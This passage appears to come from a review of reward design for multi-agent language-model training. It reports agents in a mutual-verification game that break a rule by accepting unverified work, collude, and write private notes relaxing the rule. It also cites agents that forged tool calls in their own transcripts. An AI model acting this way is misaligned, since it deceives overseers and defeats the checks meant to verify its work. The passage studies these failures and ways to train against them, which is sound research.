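The value of a message is how much it lowers Φ. If learning a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, the message is worth 2 bits. The reward includes 70 percent of this value because listeners normally miss 30 percent of messages. A message that repeats a rating everyone already knows has no value.

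A request earns what a truthful answer would be worth, up to 2 bits, multiplied by the probability that the agent with the answer will get another turn. It earns this even if no answer comes. The reward also includes several penalties:

- 0.01 for each rating an agent states, to discourage repetition
- a further 0.04 for a made-up rating
- 0.10 for an invalid request, such as asking for a rating that the agent saw at the start or that no teammate has
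- 0.10 for leaving an answerable request unanswered, which the agent that received it pays on each of its turns until it answers

A made-up rating can't earn a positive reward, even if it happens to be correct, but it does clear a request. Before the training program rescales the scores, the penalty is 0.10 for silence and 0.05 for a harmless made-up rating. A truthful answer is the best choice because it loses at most 0.01 and may earn much more.

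Another deduction, of 0.05 per speaking turn, has no effect on training because the agent has no way to avoid it. The program generates 16 possible messages for each turn and compares their scores, and all 16 scores include the same deduction.

The agents also earn rewards for using what they learn. Each agent privately chooses an option and adds up the ratings it knows. The program rewards the choice according to how likely it is to be the best, given the agent's information, so an agent that draws the right conclusion from incomplete information can earn a high reward even if its choice is wrong.

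Chen and colleagues trained three small models, with each model playing all the agents in its teams, and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. They compared this method with training that used the same environment but rewarded only the team's final result. The table gives the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100 and averaged over four runs.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for the final result | Rewarded for information |
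|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

The information rewards added between 3.5 and 4.6 points per task on average. The comparison replaces the whole reward at once, so it can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the rewards for useful messages.

Chen and colleagues also rated conversations from three of the tasks for signs of poor teamwork. After training, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8 percent of conversations, down from 26.3 percent, and went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0 percent, down from 36.4. But they withheld information in 18.7 percent, up from 18.5, and repeated steps in 85.6 percent, up from 85.1. The penalties for silence and repetition target these last two failures most directly, although the test conversations differed from the training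 task.

### Why penalising bad outcomes can fail

A designer who wants to penalise an agent for breaking a rule may see only whether harm followed. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *PROVE*, using a game by Shi and colleagues in which two agents check each other's work. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject the other's result. An agent is allowed to accept only after receiving the complete log of how the other did the task.

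In the main version of the game, messages are too short to hold a full log. An agent can send about 1,000 characters per episode, while a log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000. The rule therefore allows only rejection. But the agents solve about 87 percent of their tasks, and the game gives points when a verdict matches the actual quality of the work, so an agent expects 8.7 points from accepting without evidence and 1.3 from rejecting.

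In the first episode, Qwen3.6-27B never accepted without the log. After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdicts had been correct and wrote private notes that they could read later. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". By the sixth episode, every agent had broken the rule at least once. Over ten episodes, both agents accepted without evidence 65 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although it requires no secret agreement.

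An obvious remedy is to train the agents with a penalty for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a verdict earns 1 if it matches the quality of the work and −1 if it doesn't, and accepting incorrect work costs a further λ. If the other agent is right with probability p, the expected rewards without the log are

Accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

Reject: (1 − p) − p

Compared with rejecting, accepting gains 2 when the work is correct and loses 2 + λ when it is wrong. It is therefore the better choice whenever 2p exceeds (1 − p)(2 + λ). To make rejecting better, λ must exceed

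λ* = (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

| How often the other agent is right | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

At 87 percent, the penalty has to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward for a correct verdict. The agent receives the penalty for only 13 percent of its violations, because the others do no visible harm, so the penalty has to be larger to compensate, as it did for the monitor in the first section that caught only half of all violations. As the agents get better at their tasks, violations do visible harm less often, and the penalty has to grow without limit.

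The right penalty size depends on p, which differs between tasks and can change during training. Setting a very large penalty doesn't easily solve this, because rare, heavy penalties make the reward noisy. With λ at 12, rejecting is better by only 0.08 on average, while the reward for accepting has a standard deviation of about 4.7. An agent would need thousands of trials to detect the difference reliably. A much larger λ would increase both the difference and the noise.

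The problem arises partly because this reward also punishes the agent for correctly following the rule. If rejecting always earned 0, the threshold at 87 percent would fall by half, to about 5.7, but it would still grow without limit as p approached 1. Luo and colleagues didn't train a model with an outcome penalty for comparison, so their argument against it rests on this analysis.

### Rewarding agents for following the rule

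Luo and colleagues solve this by basing the reward on whether the evidence arrived. A program compares the messages with the original log and gives the following rewards.

| Evidence and verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete log, correct verdict | 1 |
| Complete log, incorrect verdict | −1 |
| No complete log, reject | 0 |
| No complete log, accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better by 1, however reliable the other agent is. A correct verdict with the log earns more than rejecting without it, so the agents have a reason to obtain evidence when they can.

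The training program rewards each part of an agent's behaviour separately. A message earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because it can help either of them verify the work. A private note earns the reward for the agent's next verdict. The steps of the agent's own task earn 1 if the agent's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The program then compares each step with the same step in three other runs of the same tasks, so it can reinforce a correct rejection even in a run where the agents usually broke the rule.

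Training used 192 games of six episodes and changed only a small set of added weights. The agents still saw the game's original points and feedback, which favoured breaking the rule. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten task sequences it had not seen in training. They used two versions of the game, one with the short messages and one in which the agents could send the full log.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
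|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accepted without the log, short messages | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log, short messages | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accepted incorrect work, both versions | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Tasks solved correctly, both versions | 87.0% | 86.5% |

When the complete log arrived, the agents accepted 92.3 percent of the time, about as often as before training, so they had not learned to reject everything.

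The improvement was smaller when the agents could send the log. The share of verdicts that accepted work without a complete log fell from 47.5 to 33.0 percent, so the agents still broke the rule fairly often. The strict comparison exaggerates how often they did, because it rejects logs with changes in formatting. With a check that compared only letters and digits, acceptance without the log fell from 35.0 to 21.0 percent.

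After four rounds of updates, a version that did not reward the agents for their own tasks solved 80.8 percent of those tasks in six-episode games, compared with 86.7 percent for the full method. It also colluded in 25.0 percent of episodes, compared with 8.3 percent for the full method. The same weights control how an agent does its own work and how it checks the other agent's, so training only the checking can make its own work worse.

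The effect carried over to some changes in the game. Collusion disappeared when the rule was reworded or messages were half as long, and fell from 51.7 to 1.7 percent when messages were twice as long. The trained agents also resisted untrained partners, accepting without the log in 8.5 percent of their verdicts, compared with 69.0 percent for their partners.

The private notes help explain the change. When told that a rejection had been wrong, the original model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78 percent of the time. After writing such a note, it accepted without the log in the next episode 72 percent of the time. The trained model wrote such notes 32 percent of the time and acted on them only 9 percent of the time.

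These experiments used one environment and one pair of roles. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as accepting code only after its tests pass, and a record that the agents can't alter. Luo and colleagues note that agents can alter the record in practice. They cite an investigation by the research organisation METR into a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents had forged tool calls in their own transcripts.

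### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

Shi and colleagues' game shows that incentives in a prompt can strongly affect a model's behaviour. The original Qwen model's weights didn't change during the ten episodes, but the points and feedback led it to break a rule in the same prompt. The effect varied between models. On the same ten sequences, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 percent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Terra in 56 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85 percent.

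Removing the incentive to collude may not stop agents from colluding. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Cahyono (2026) in which agents that had learned to collude kept accepting unverified work after the incentive was gone and they had a new partner. They also cite work that reduced collusion by changing the payoffs, including a method by Liu and colleagues (2026) that rewards agents for reporting collusion and penalises them for taking part in it.

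Public goods games test more directly how language models respond to a conflict between their own payoff and the group's. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. A player who kept all 20 tokens therefore earned 12 more than by contributing them, so fines totalling more than 12 tokens per round would make free-riding unprofitable.

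People typically contribute about half their tokens at first, then gradually less, and they contribute more when they can fine one another. The models' contributions stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, regardless of model size. The models contributed more when the prompt gave the game no fixed end, but they did not start to free-ride in a final round that the prompt clearly identified. A player who calculated its own payoff would have free-ridden in that round, because nobody could respond afterwards.

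Teo concludes that these models recall a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working out the best choice from the situation. If so, a fine in one round would probably do little to change a model's contribution in the next, because deterrence depends on players adjusting to what happens to them.

Teo cites evidence that other models behave differently. In two studies from 2025, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, models trained to reason step by step were more likely to free-ride in public goods games. In a comparison by Affonso (2026) of 25 models across 38 games, the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative one, and these models did defect in the last round when they knew the game was about to end.

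An announced fine might deter a model that free-rides because it has calculated the payoffs, since a large enough fine would give contributing the higher payoff. A designer could test whether a model calculates this way by running the five-player game several times, announcing a fine of 0.3 in some games and 0.5 in others. A player gains 0.4 by keeping its unit, so a model that maximises its own payoff would free-ride under the smaller fine and contribute under the larger one. A model that only reproduces how people usually play such games would probably contribute about the same amount under both.
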